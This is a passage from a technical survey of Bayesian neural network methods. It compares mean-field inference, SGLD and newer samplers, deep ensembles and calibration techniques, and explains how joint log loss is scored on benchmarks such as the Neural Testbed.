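Foong and colleagues then checked that exact inference behaves differently. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units and exact inference on its infinitely wide counterpart. Both gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters, while mean-field inference and MC dropout were as confident there as at the data.

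### Do deeper networks solve the problem?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that making the weights independent matters much less in deep networks, because multiplying several layers of independent weights produces correlated results. In the two-weight model, suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are replaced with the products $vu_1$ and $vu_2$, where all three factors are independent. If $v$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have mean 0.949 and variance 0.1, then each product has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9 because they share the factor $v$. For networks without nonlinear units, Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers are enough to allow a non-zero covariance between any two entries of the combined weight matrix.

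Foong and colleagues found a similar flexibility in networks with two hidden layers. Such a network can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired, with either mean-field weights or MC dropout. The theorem says nothing about covariances between outputs, and the mean-field construction behind it shows why that matters. One unit in the second hidden layer carries the mean $m(x)$, another carries the desired standard deviation $s(x)$, and a single random weight $w$ multiplies the second:

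$$f(x)\approx m(x)+w\,s(x),\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The outputs at any two inputs are then almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on the same $w$. The mean and variance can be right at every input while the joint prediction is badly wrong.

Optimisation may also fail to find the good distributions that a deep network can express. In Foong and colleagues' tests, mean-field inference was often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap between clusters of data, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started from a distribution with the correct extra uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the objective is part of the problem as well as the optimiser.

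They also tried using the uncertainty to choose which examples to label, on a dataset of 11,934 measurements of ship engines. They started from 5 random examples and added 50 more, each time picking the one with the most uncertain prediction. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, this gave about a third of the test error of choosing at random. With mean-field inference and one hidden layer, the error was 0.94 when choosing by uncertainty and only 0.15 when choosing at random. With four hidden layers the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so choosing by uncertainty was no longer harmful but had no clear benefit.

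Farquhar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion partly because they measured performance on deep image classifiers, where they found no significant difference between diagonal and full-covariance versions of one method. Foong and colleagues instead tested whether the approximation resembled exact inference on small regression problems. Mean-field weights can therefore be adequate for classifying images and still give poor uncertainty between data points. Neither comparison tests joint predictions.

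*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) shows that width causes a different problem. If the activation function is odd, such as tanh, and the label noise is normally distributed, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the hidden layers widen, whatever the data and however many layers there are. This happens because the complexity cost of the best fit stays below a limit that doesn't depend on width, and in a very wide network, a mean-field distribution can't move predictions far from the prior's without exceeding that limit.

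In an example with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's mean once the width passed 1,000. The true posterior does not behave this way. Coker and colleagues note that their bounds are too loose to be useful at commonly used widths, and that convergence may not occur with ReLU units, although mean-field ReLU networks can still underfit.

### The SGLD update

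Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the simplest form of SGMCMC. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, obtained it by adding noise to stochastic gradient descent. With $N$ training examples, a random batch of $n$ and a step size $\delta_t$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\delta_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\ln p(\theta_t)+\frac Nn\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\delta_t I)$$

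The factor $N/n$ scales the batch's contribution up to the size of the whole dataset. The gradient moves the weights towards regions of high posterior probability, and the noise $\eta_t$ moves them away at random. When the steps are small, these two effects balance, so the chain of weights spends time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

In most training code, a learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient of the average loss. The corresponding step size is $\delta=2\alpha/N$, so the noise added to each weight needs a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\alpha/N}$. Omitting the $N$ makes the noise far too large.

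Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, which adds a second source of noise to the update. If $V$ is the variance of the batch gradient, this noise adds $\delta^2V/4$ to the variance of each step, while the deliberate noise adds $\delta$. Early in training, when steps are large, the batch noise can dominate and the algorithm behaves like ordinary gradient descent. As the steps shrink, the deliberate noise becomes larger than the batch noise and the algorithm starts to sample.

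Welling and Teh required the step sizes to satisfy

$$\sum_t\delta_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\delta_t^2<\infty$$

The first condition lets the chain reach any region from any starting point. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the errors from batch noise to fade. Their argument for convergence was informal. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) proved convergence in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, requiring only that the step sizes decrease to zero and sum to infinity, plus technical conditions that keep the chain from running off to infinity.

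They found that the best schedule shrinks the steps in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, too slowly to satisfy the second condition above. The error also falls as $t^{-1/3}$, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for standard Monte Carlo, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100. These results describe the limit of infinitely many steps and give little guidance on how good a finite run will be.

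### The bias from a constant step size

Many practitioners keep the step size constant, because a chain with shrinking steps moves ever more slowly. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) traces the resulting bias to two causes, the finite length of the steps and the noise in the batch gradients. Both have an exact formula when the posterior of a single weight is normal with variance $s^2$ and the batch noise has constant variance $V$. The chain then settles into a distribution with variance

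$$s^2\cdot\frac{1+\delta V/4}{1-\delta/(4s^2)}$$

Take the one-weight model used above for dropout, which estimates a constant from 10,000 observations and has a posterior standard deviation of 0.010. With batches of 100, $V$ is 1,000,000, and the formula gives:

| Learning rate on the average loss | Step size δ | Standard deviation of the samples | Steps needed to forget the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
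| 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.035 | about 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.000004 | 0.014 | about 50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000004 | 0.010 | about 5,000 |

The largest step size inflates the uncertainty by a factor of 3.5. The smallest gives accurate uncertainty, but the chain needs about 50 passes through the data to produce one effectively independent sample. Larger batches reduce $V$ and therefore the bias, but each step takes more computation.

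### A worked run with burn-in, thinning and momentum

The Neural Testbed used SGLD with a constant learning rate, which it tuned over four values from 0.0001 to 0.005. Each run took 500,000 steps, with one batch per step. The first 100,000 were burn-in, the period in which the chain is still moving from its starting point towards the region of high posterior probability. Networks from this period reflect the initialisation, so the testbed discarded them. From the remaining 400,000 steps it kept one network in every 1,000, which left 400 networks to average with equal weight. (With shrinking steps, Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size, because otherwise the slow final part of the chain would count too heavily.)

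Thinning means keeping only some of the samples. It saves memory and prediction time, and loses little if neighbouring networks are almost identical. Whether 1,000 steps are enough to separate two samples depends on how fast the chain moves. In the one-weight example, samples 1,000 steps apart are practically independent at a learning rate of 0.02. At 0.0002 their correlation is 0.82, and 400 such samples carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. Memory also becomes a constraint for larger models, since a network with 11 million weights takes about 45 megabytes at standard precision and 400 copies need about 18 gigabytes.

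The testbed's experiments included SGLD with and without momentum. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous movement, here 0.9, to each new step, so the chain keeps moving in a consistent direction instead of wandering back and forth. This amplifies the effect of a steady gradient up to ten times. It amplifies the noise by the same factor, which multiplies the noise variance by up to a hundred. To keep the gradient and noise in the right balance for small steps, the variance of the added noise must be $(1-0.9)\,\delta$, a tenth of its value in the plain update.

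According to Osband and colleagues, SGMCMC needed orders of magnitude more computation than competing methods, even on these small problems.

### Slow movement between peaks

A long run doesn't guarantee varied samples. A chain that takes small steps has to cross regions of low probability to get from one peak of the posterior to another. The log posterior has a term for each example, so these valleys deepen as the dataset grows. If the average loss rises by only 0.01 between two peaks, then with 10,000 examples the posterior density there is lower by a factor of $e^{100}$, and the chain will practically never cross.

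Welling and Teh demonstrated SGLD on a posterior with two peaks, and the samples matched it closely. But that model had two parameters and 100 data points, and the chain ran for a million steps (10,000 passes with a batch size of one). If a chain in a large network stays near one peak, its 400 samples are variations on a single solution. Their predictions can then agree on inputs where networks from other peaks would predict differently, which makes the joint prediction too confident.

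One remedy is cyclical SGLD, which repeatedly raises the step size to help the chain escape a peak of the posterior and then lowers it to collect samples. Another is to run several chains from different starting weights, although, as with a deep ensemble, the share of samples from each peak may not match that peak's posterior probability.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that deep networks sampled with SGMCMC predicted better if the posterior was artificially sharpened. They raised it to a power $1/T$:

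$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature, and a posterior with $T<1$ is called cold. To sample from a cold posterior with SGLD, one multiplies the variance of the added noise by $T$. For a normal posterior, a temperature of 0.1 divides all variances and covariances by ten. If the prior and likelihood were right and the sampling exact, we would have no reason to expect such an improvement from cooling.

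Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions fails. Wenzel and colleagues judged their sampler accurate enough and, according to Foong and colleagues, suspected the prior. Two later explanations attribute the effect to the likelihood instead. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and traced it largely to data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image. Augmentation makes it unclear how many independent examples the likelihood should count.

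Laurence Aitchison pointed to how people assemble benchmark datasets. If an image is included only when several labellers agree, its label is stronger evidence than one labeller's opinion. With $S$ labellers, the probability that all choose the given label is the $S$th power of the probability that one does, which sharpens the likelihood just as a temperature of $1/S$ would.

Another explanation is possible for variational methods. Reducing the weight on the complexity cost often improves Bayes by Backprop, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may undo the excessive pull towards the prior in wide mean-field networks. That pull would be a fault of the approximation, so it can't explain the results from accurate samplers. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different experiments.

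A temperature chosen by marginal log loss may not suit joint predictions, because cooling reduces the disagreement between sampled networks and therefore the dependence between labels. If the goal is joint prediction, the temperature should be tuned on a joint score.

### Samplers of 2025 and 2026

Recent samplers save time by starting from trained networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, train a deep ensemble and then start one chain from each member. Their sampler, MILE, moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. If the motion were exact, the sampler's energy would stay constant, so changes in energy measure the error from finite steps and can be used to tune the step size automatically.

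Each chain runs 50,000 steps of warmup and tuning, then 10,000 sampling steps, from which it keeps 100 or 1,000 networks. Every step needs two gradients, so the amount of computation is known in advance. The older No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, took about seven to nine times as long. On six small regression datasets, sampling with MILE took between one and four times as long as training the ensemble and gave better predictive scores on all of them. On the largest, a protein dataset, training took 12 minutes and sampling another 20, compared with 153 minutes for the older sampler.

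MILE computes each gradient on the full dataset, which limits it to moderate amounts of data. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to small batches. The direct adaptation failed because batch noise is larger for some weights than others, which distorts the sampled distribution. The paper's version, pSMILE, rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise, rejects steps with unusually large energy errors and adjusts the step size as it runs.

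The rescaling reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On a ten-dimensional normal distribution with unequal noise, it lowered a standardised measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038. The same measure was 0.184 for SGLD and 0.0001 for the full-batch sampler.

pSMILE ran on an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, where its marginal log loss was 0.260. A deep ensemble scored 0.303, but cyclical SGLD, a much older method, scored 0.258. On a 22-million-weight image model, pSMILE was slightly ahead of cyclical SGLD, at 0.771 against 0.782. The main practical gain over older small-batch samplers is easier tuning. On a small language model, pSMILE improved on the ensemble at every initial step size tested, over four orders of magnitude, while a standard momentum-based sampler became much worse when the step size was badly chosen.

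## How the methods compare on single predictions

Deep ensembles and SGMCMC take far more computation than a single network, but in the Neural Testbed the extra computation made almost no difference to predictions for one input at a time. On benchmarks of real images, however, ensembles clearly improve both log loss and calibration. Part of this discrepancy may come from how carefully the researchers tuned the single network and how well its architecture suited the data.

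### Setting up a fair comparison

The main score should be log loss on held-out examples. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a useful second score, because log loss mixes calibration with sharpness. To compute it, one takes the confidence of each prediction, meaning the probability of the label it favours, and sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten of equal width. For each bin $b$ one compares the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

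$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If a bin contains 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, its gap is 0.1.

The choice of bins affects ECE. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.85, so the gap is zero, although each half is off by 0.08. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but they contain fewer examples and are noisier. With 100 examples in a bin and a confidence of 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated predictor has an average gap of about 0.024 by chance. ECE also uses only the probability of the most likely label. It is best reported alongside log loss, with the same bins and test set for every method.

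The baseline should be a single network with tuned weight decay. Otherwise a Bayesian method may get credit for an improvement that better regularisation of one network would also have produced. Jordahn and colleagues found that ensembles of dropout networks beat plain ensembles on sentence-sentiment and molecular data, and they suggest that better-tuned regularisation may be responsible, rather than the averaging over masks.

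Equal tuning effort means the same validation data, the same selection score and a similar budget for every method. The budget can be counted in settings or in computation, and the two counts may rank the methods differently. *Evaluating Predictive Distributions* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Neural Testbed, lists the options tried for each method. These combine into 24 settings for SGMCMC, at least 120 for MC dropout and 1,728 for Bayes by Backprop, some of them equivalent. But an SGMCMC run took 500,000 steps, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 for Bayes by Backprop. The SGMCMC search therefore used about 12 million training steps, and the Bayes by Backprop search about 2.6 million.

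### How the Neural Testbed works

Each problem in the testbed begins with a random network that generates the labels. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and two outputs, one per class. Its weights come from a standard random initialisation, except that the biases in the first layer have a variance of ½. The testbed divides the outputs by a number called the temperature and converts them into two probabilities that add up to one. A low temperature makes the labels nearly deterministic, and a high one makes them noisy. (This temperature belongs to the data and is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior.)

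An evaluation has four steps:

1. Draw a generating network, then draw training inputs from a two-dimensional normal distribution and labels from the network's probabilities.
2. Train the method from scratch on these examples.
3. Draw new inputs from the same distribution and label them with the same generating network.
4. Compare the probability $\hat P(y\mid x)$ that the method gave to each label with the probability $P^*(y\mid x)$ under the generating network.

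The score is the KL loss, which for single labels is the average of

$$\ln\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{\hat P(y\mid x)}$$

over many test examples and many generating networks. It equals the log loss minus the log loss of the true probabilities. The testbed averages it over three temperatures and over training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples. New problems cost nothing to generate, so researchers can keep developing a method without overfitting to one fixed dataset.

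A score of zero would require knowing the generating network exactly, which no method can be expected to do from a few training examples. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that the exact posterior has the lowest expected loss achievable from the training data alone.

For each method, the team chose the settings that minimized the first-order KL loss plus one tenth of the tenth-order KL loss. Dividing by ten puts the joint loss on the same scale as the loss for one label. This rule affects the methods slightly differently. A single network's joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions, so its expected tenth-order loss is exactly ten times its first-order loss, and the rule selects the settings with the best marginal predictions. For the other methods, the chosen settings may sacrifice some marginal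 accuracy to improve joint predictions.

### Nearly equal scores

The single network, the deep ensemble, MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop all had a first-order KL loss between 0.128 and 0.129, while SGMCMC had a loss of 0.122. A loss of 0.128 means the method gave the observed label, on geometric average, about 88.0% of the probability that the generating network gave it. A loss of 0.122 means about 88.5%.

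Osband and colleagues write in one place that none of the methods significantly outperforms a well-tuned single network, and in another that most do not, so it is unclear whether they consider SGMCMC's lead statistically significant. The lead is small either way, and the methods differ much more when they predict ten labels together.

If SGMCMC comes close to the exact posterior on these small problems, the single network is already within about 0.006 of the best possible score, and no Bayesian method could improve on it much for single predictions. The testbed doesn't compute the exact posterior, so it can't show how close SGMCMC comes.

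### Benchmarks in which the methods differ

On real images, ensembles often do better than a single network. Jordahn and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Using an ensemble of ten instead of a single network lowered the ECE from 0.032 to 0.009 and the log loss from 0.222 to 0.143, and raised accuracy from 93.8% to 95.3%.

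Osband and colleagues attribute the lack of such gains in the testbed partly to tuning. They tuned every method by KL loss and allowed settings such as weight decay to vary with the noise level and the amount of data, so the single network was also tuned to produce good probabilities. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training when validation log loss no longer improved, but used one fixed weight decay for their CIFAR networks, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

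The match between model and data may also matter. In the testbed, the trained networks have much the same architecture as the network that generates the labels, so a single network can learn the right kind of function, which may leave averaging fewer errors to correct. Some of the team's experiments on real data fit this idea but didn't test it directly. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, no method beat the single network at single predictions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ensembles beat it even with plenty of training data, and the team concluded that the synthetic problems lack some features of real images. But in the 2022 follow-up, all the methods made similarly good single predictions on the real datasets after tuning. The size of the gain therefore seems to depend on both the dataset and the tuning.

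Settings also don't always transfer from synthetic to real problems. For each method, Osband and colleagues correlated the performance of different settings on the testbed with their performance on ten real datasets. With little training data, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.77 for the single network, the ensemble, dropout and SGMCMC. For Bayes by Backprop it was −0.48, so the settings that did best on the testbed tended to do badly on real data. With more training data, its correlation rose to 0.76.

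The methods can also differ when the test inputs are unlike the training inputs. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods on small artificial problems. In one regression task, 80 of the 82 training inputs lay between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6. The test inputs were spread evenly from −6 to 6, so a third of them fell between −2 and 2, where there were only two training examples. Every method used the same prior, with no tuning of its scale.

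The 95% intervals contained 46% of the observations for Bayes by Backprop, 60% for dropout, 75% for SGLD and 84% for the ensemble. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, reached only 86%. In the testbed, by contrast, training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so gaps in the training data matter less.

### How close are the predictions to the posterior's?

A method can score well while approximating the posterior poorly. In another task, Yao and colleagues left a gap in the training data. One variational method gave the same average prediction as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but much less uncertainty in the gap, yet its test log-likelihood was better (−0.25 against −0.42). The true function happened to pass through the narrow band it predicted. The measure may also have favoured it, because averaging the logarithm of the likelihood over sampled networks, instead of taking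 the logarithm of the average, penalises disagreement between networks even where that disagreement is justified.

Izmailov and colleagues compared predictions directly with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a much larger problem. They trained a 20-layer image network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which left 720 networks. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the training data, so the whole run took about 61 million passes, including those for the discarded samples.

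To check whether the chains agreed, they compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the standard diagnostic was below 1.1, where 1 means the chains are indistinguishable. The reference is therefore good but imperfect, and all three chains may have missed some regions of the posterior.

The comparison uses two measures of similarity. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which two methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their label probabilities, averaged over test images. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no label gets positive probability from both methods on any image.

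| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with reference | Total variation from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Cyclical SGMCMC with momentum | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One Hamiltonian chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

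The last row shows how closely two runs of the reference method match. Cyclical SGMCMC comes nearest to that level. Only the single network is further from the reference than mean-field variational inference, the family that includes Bayes by Backprop. The study did not include MC dropout. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles are closer to the reference than SGLD in total variation, but their results show SGLD slightly closer. On artificially corrupted images, the ensemble had the higher agreement, at 79.3% against 78.0%, so the two methods are best regarded as about equally close.

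Methods closer to the posterior did not always predict better. The single network was overconfident, and all the other methods were somewhat underconfident, including the reference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated, while SGLD's confidence was closer to HMC's. On the corrupted images, HMC averaged 70.9% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 78.8% for SGLD. Accurate sampling gives the predictions that the chosen prior and likelihood imply, and those can be poor when the images change.

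All these measures compare marginal predictions, not the dependence between labels.

### Plain ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian networks

The 2025 comparison of plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks by Jordahn and colleagues, described above for log loss, also measured calibration. It included MC dropout and several methods that add spread around an already trained network. One of these, SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a normal distribution to the weights it visits. Another fits a normal distribution to the last layer only, using the curvature of the loss. Log loss and ECE on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, show how the ranking changes with the number of members:

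| Type of member | Members | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 log loss | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 0.222 | 0.032 | 1.022 | 0.066 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.180 | 0.009 | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| Plain network | 20 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.755 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | 20 | 0.143 | 0.018 | 0.772 | 0.079 |
| MC dropout | 20 | 0.147 | 0.015 | 0.797 | 0.068 |

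Calibration follows the same pattern as log loss. The Bayesian versions are better with one member and the plain ensemble is better with 20, even though Jordahn and colleagues tuned the Bayesian versions more. With SWAG, for example, they tried 21 learning rates for every trained network.

A likely reason is that averaging makes predictions less confident. This helps when the members are overconfident, but if they are already calibrated, the average can be underconfident. The same effect may explain why the ECE of plain ensembles on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.019 with two members and then rose to 0.049 with 20. Log loss kept improving, from 0.885 to 0.755, so anyone choosing the ensemble size by ECE alone would have picked two members, which is far too few.

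Jordahn and colleagues checked several other explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference, so sampling error was not the cause. Weighting the members unequally didn't help either, because the weights that best fitted the validation data were almost exactly equal. But reducing the spread around each member improved log loss in nearly every case they tried. In some mid-sized SWAG ensembles, a reduced spread beat both the full spread and no spread. The spread that suits a single network is therefore too large for a member of an ensemble, and tuning the members together might work better.

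For single predictions, the results favour an ensemble of plain networks when there is enough memory for ten or more. With room for only one or two, adding spread to each network's weights is usually worthwhile. The last-layer method needs little extra memory to do this, whereas SWAG stores the equivalent of many extra copies of each network's weights.

### Recalibration by temperature

Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct confidence after training. It divides the logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities, by a temperature $T$. Values above 1 make the predictions less confident, and values below 1 make them more confident. With two classes, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Practitioners choose $T$ to minimise log loss on held-out examples. Scaling never changes which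 label a single network favours, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

In an ensemble, one can apply the temperature to the averaged probabilities or to each member's probabilities before averaging. The first option cannot correct the dependence between labels, because it uses only the marginal predictions. In the earlier example of two networks and two photographs, swapping the networks' predictions for the second photograph lowers the probability that both show cats from 0.41 to 0.09 but leaves both averages at 0.5. So any correction to the averages gives the same result before and after the swap.

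Applying a temperature to each member does change the joint prediction. Before the swap, the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both photographs. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability of two cats falls from 0.41 to 0.31. With a temperature of ½, it rises to 0.49. The marginals stay at 0.5 in every case, so we can't tell which temperature is right from single labels for these photographs. If all the members make identical predictions, no temperature can add the missing dependence between the labels.

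Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead of one. The name stands for "joint uncertainty calibration", but here "joint" means adjusting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, not predicting several labels together. If $f_m(x)$ is the vector of logits from member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over members, the adjusted logits are

$$\frac{\bar f(x)+c_2\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}$$

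The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature applied to every member. The constant $c_2$ increases or reduces the disagreement between members. The method converts the adjusted logits into probabilities and averages them. It sets both constants to minimize log loss on held-out single labels.

Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.70. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$, these become 0.96 and 0.25, and the average falls to 0.61. Applying a temperature of 2 to the original average would lower it by almost the same amount, to 0.60. But that temperature would also lower every other prediction of 0.70, including those on which the networks agree, whereas doubling $c_2$ leaves predictions unchanged where all the networks agree. Single labels can therefore help to choose $c_2$, provided that the networks disagree more on some inputs than on others.

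Heiss and colleagues tested their method on six text-classification tasks, using either all of the training data or a tenth of it. The ensembles had 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models, with 17 million to 770 million parameters. With 50 models, their method had a lower log loss than both the uncalibrated and the temperature-scaled ensembles in all 12 cases, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Five models with the two-constant correction usually did better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling, and needed about a tenth of the computation for prediction.

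With more training data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-member ensembles fell on all six tasks, as it should, while their estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent decline. But the main experiments scored only single labels, so they did not test the dependence between labels for different inputs. Changing $c_2$ also changes this dependence, and a value that improves the marginals may not give the right dependence.

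## Scoring several predictions together

Testing the dependence between labels requires scoring several of them at once, usually by joint log loss. This loss is simple to define but hard to estimate for large groups of test inputs, and scoring small random groups may provide almost no information beyond that from scoring labels one at a time.

### Computing the joint log loss

A test batch is a group of $\tau$ inputs with known labels. To score a trained method on test batches:

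1. Take $M$ networks from the method, such as ensemble members or dropout masks.
2. For each network, multiply the probabilities it gives to the observed labels.
3. Average the $M$ products.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the average.
5. Repeat for many test batches and average the losses.

The Neural Testbed takes 1,000 networks from each method and averages over 1,000 batches per problem.

Suppose the two networks from the cat-and-dog example form an ensemble, with "cat" as label 1 and "dog" as label 0. At both inputs, the first network gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The ensemble's marginal probabilities are therefore 0.5, and assuming independence gives each of the four label combinations a probability of 0.25.

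| Observed labels | First member | Second member | Average | Joint log loss | Loss assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| (0,0) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1.39 |

Compared with assuming independence, the ensemble's loss is 0.49 lower when the labels match and 1.02 higher when they differ. Its average loss is therefore lower if the labels match in more than 67% of batches. If they match in 82%, as the ensemble predicts, its average loss is 1.16. If they match in only half, its average loss is 1.65, which is worse than assuming independence.

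Predicting the labels one at a time gives the same loss. The first label adds 0.69. If that label is 1, Bayes' rule changes the members' weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, so a second 1 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and adds 0.20. The total is 0.89, as in the table. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) conclude in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* that marginal log loss is useful for evaluating a model that stays fixed after training, and joint log loss for evaluating one that keeps updating as labels arrive.

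Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, studied transformers that do this updating explicitly, predicting each label from the labels before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a joint probability directly, without sampling networks. The order of the labels should not affect that probability, but Mittal and colleagues proved that several architectures designed to guarantee this fail to do so. Averaging over networks avoids the problem because each network's label probabilities are multiplied together, which gives the same result in any order.

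### Underflow and too few networks

Products of many probabilities can become too small for a computer to store. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 150 factors of 0.5 give a product of zero, and so do ten factors of 0.00001. If this happens for every network, the loss becomes infinite.

The remedy is to add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Let $\ell_m=\sum_t\ln p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_m)$ be the total for network $m$, and let $\ell_{\max}$ be the largest of these totals. Then

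$$\text{joint log loss}=-\ell_{\max}-\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\ell_m-\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

At least one term in the sum is $e^0=1$, so the sum cannot be zero. If two networks have totals of −200 and −203, the loss is 200.64, although both products would have rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Averaging the totals $\ell_m$ themselves is wrong. In the two-member example, it gives 2.41 for all four combinations of labels, which hides the dependence between the labels.

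Sampling too few networks also distorts the score. For dropout or Bayes by Backprop, averaging the products over $M$ sampled networks gives an unbiased estimate of the joint probability. But its negative logarithm, the loss, is too high on average, because an underestimate raises the loss more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. When $M$ is large, the bias is roughly $V/(2MP^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the products across networks and $P$ is the true joint probability.

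Suppose half of all the networks a method can produce behave like the first member above and half like the second, and both labels are 1. The true loss is 0.89. Estimates of it average 2.41 with one sampled network, 0.95 with ten and 0.90 with 100. It is therefore worth doubling $M$ to see whether the score changes. A deep ensemble's score involves no sampling, because its trained members are the whole predictor.

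The number of networks needed to estimate the joint loss can grow exponentially with the order. Osband and colleagues give the example of a method whose networks are each certain of their labels but together cover every combination of $\tau$ binary labels equally. Each combination has a probability of $2^{-\tau}$, but a sampled network gives the observed one a probability of either 0 or 1. At order 10, there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 sampled networks matches the observed labels, in which case the estimated loss is infinite. At order 100, one would need around $10^{30}$ networks.

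The first version of the Neural Testbed used order 100, with a different estimator. It drew 1,000 networks and used random planes to divide them into up to 128 cells according to their predictions on the test batch. It averaged the predictions within each cell, multiplied these averages across the inputs, and then averaged the products over the cells, weighting each cell by its number of networks. This avoids most zeros but discards any dependence that comes from differences between networks in the same cell. Osband and colleagues conjectured that the method is accurate under suitable conditions but did not prove it. The later version used order 10 and the plain average.

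### Two references for the KL loss

Osband and colleagues use $\mathbf d_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\tau}$ for the KL loss relative to the true environment, the process that generated the labels, while Wen and colleagues use the same symbol for the KL loss relative to the exact posterior's prediction.

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Inference in Deep Learning*, proved how the two are related. Write $P^*$ for the joint prediction of the true environment, $\bar P$ for that of the exact posterior and $\hat P$ for that of the method. For any observed labels,

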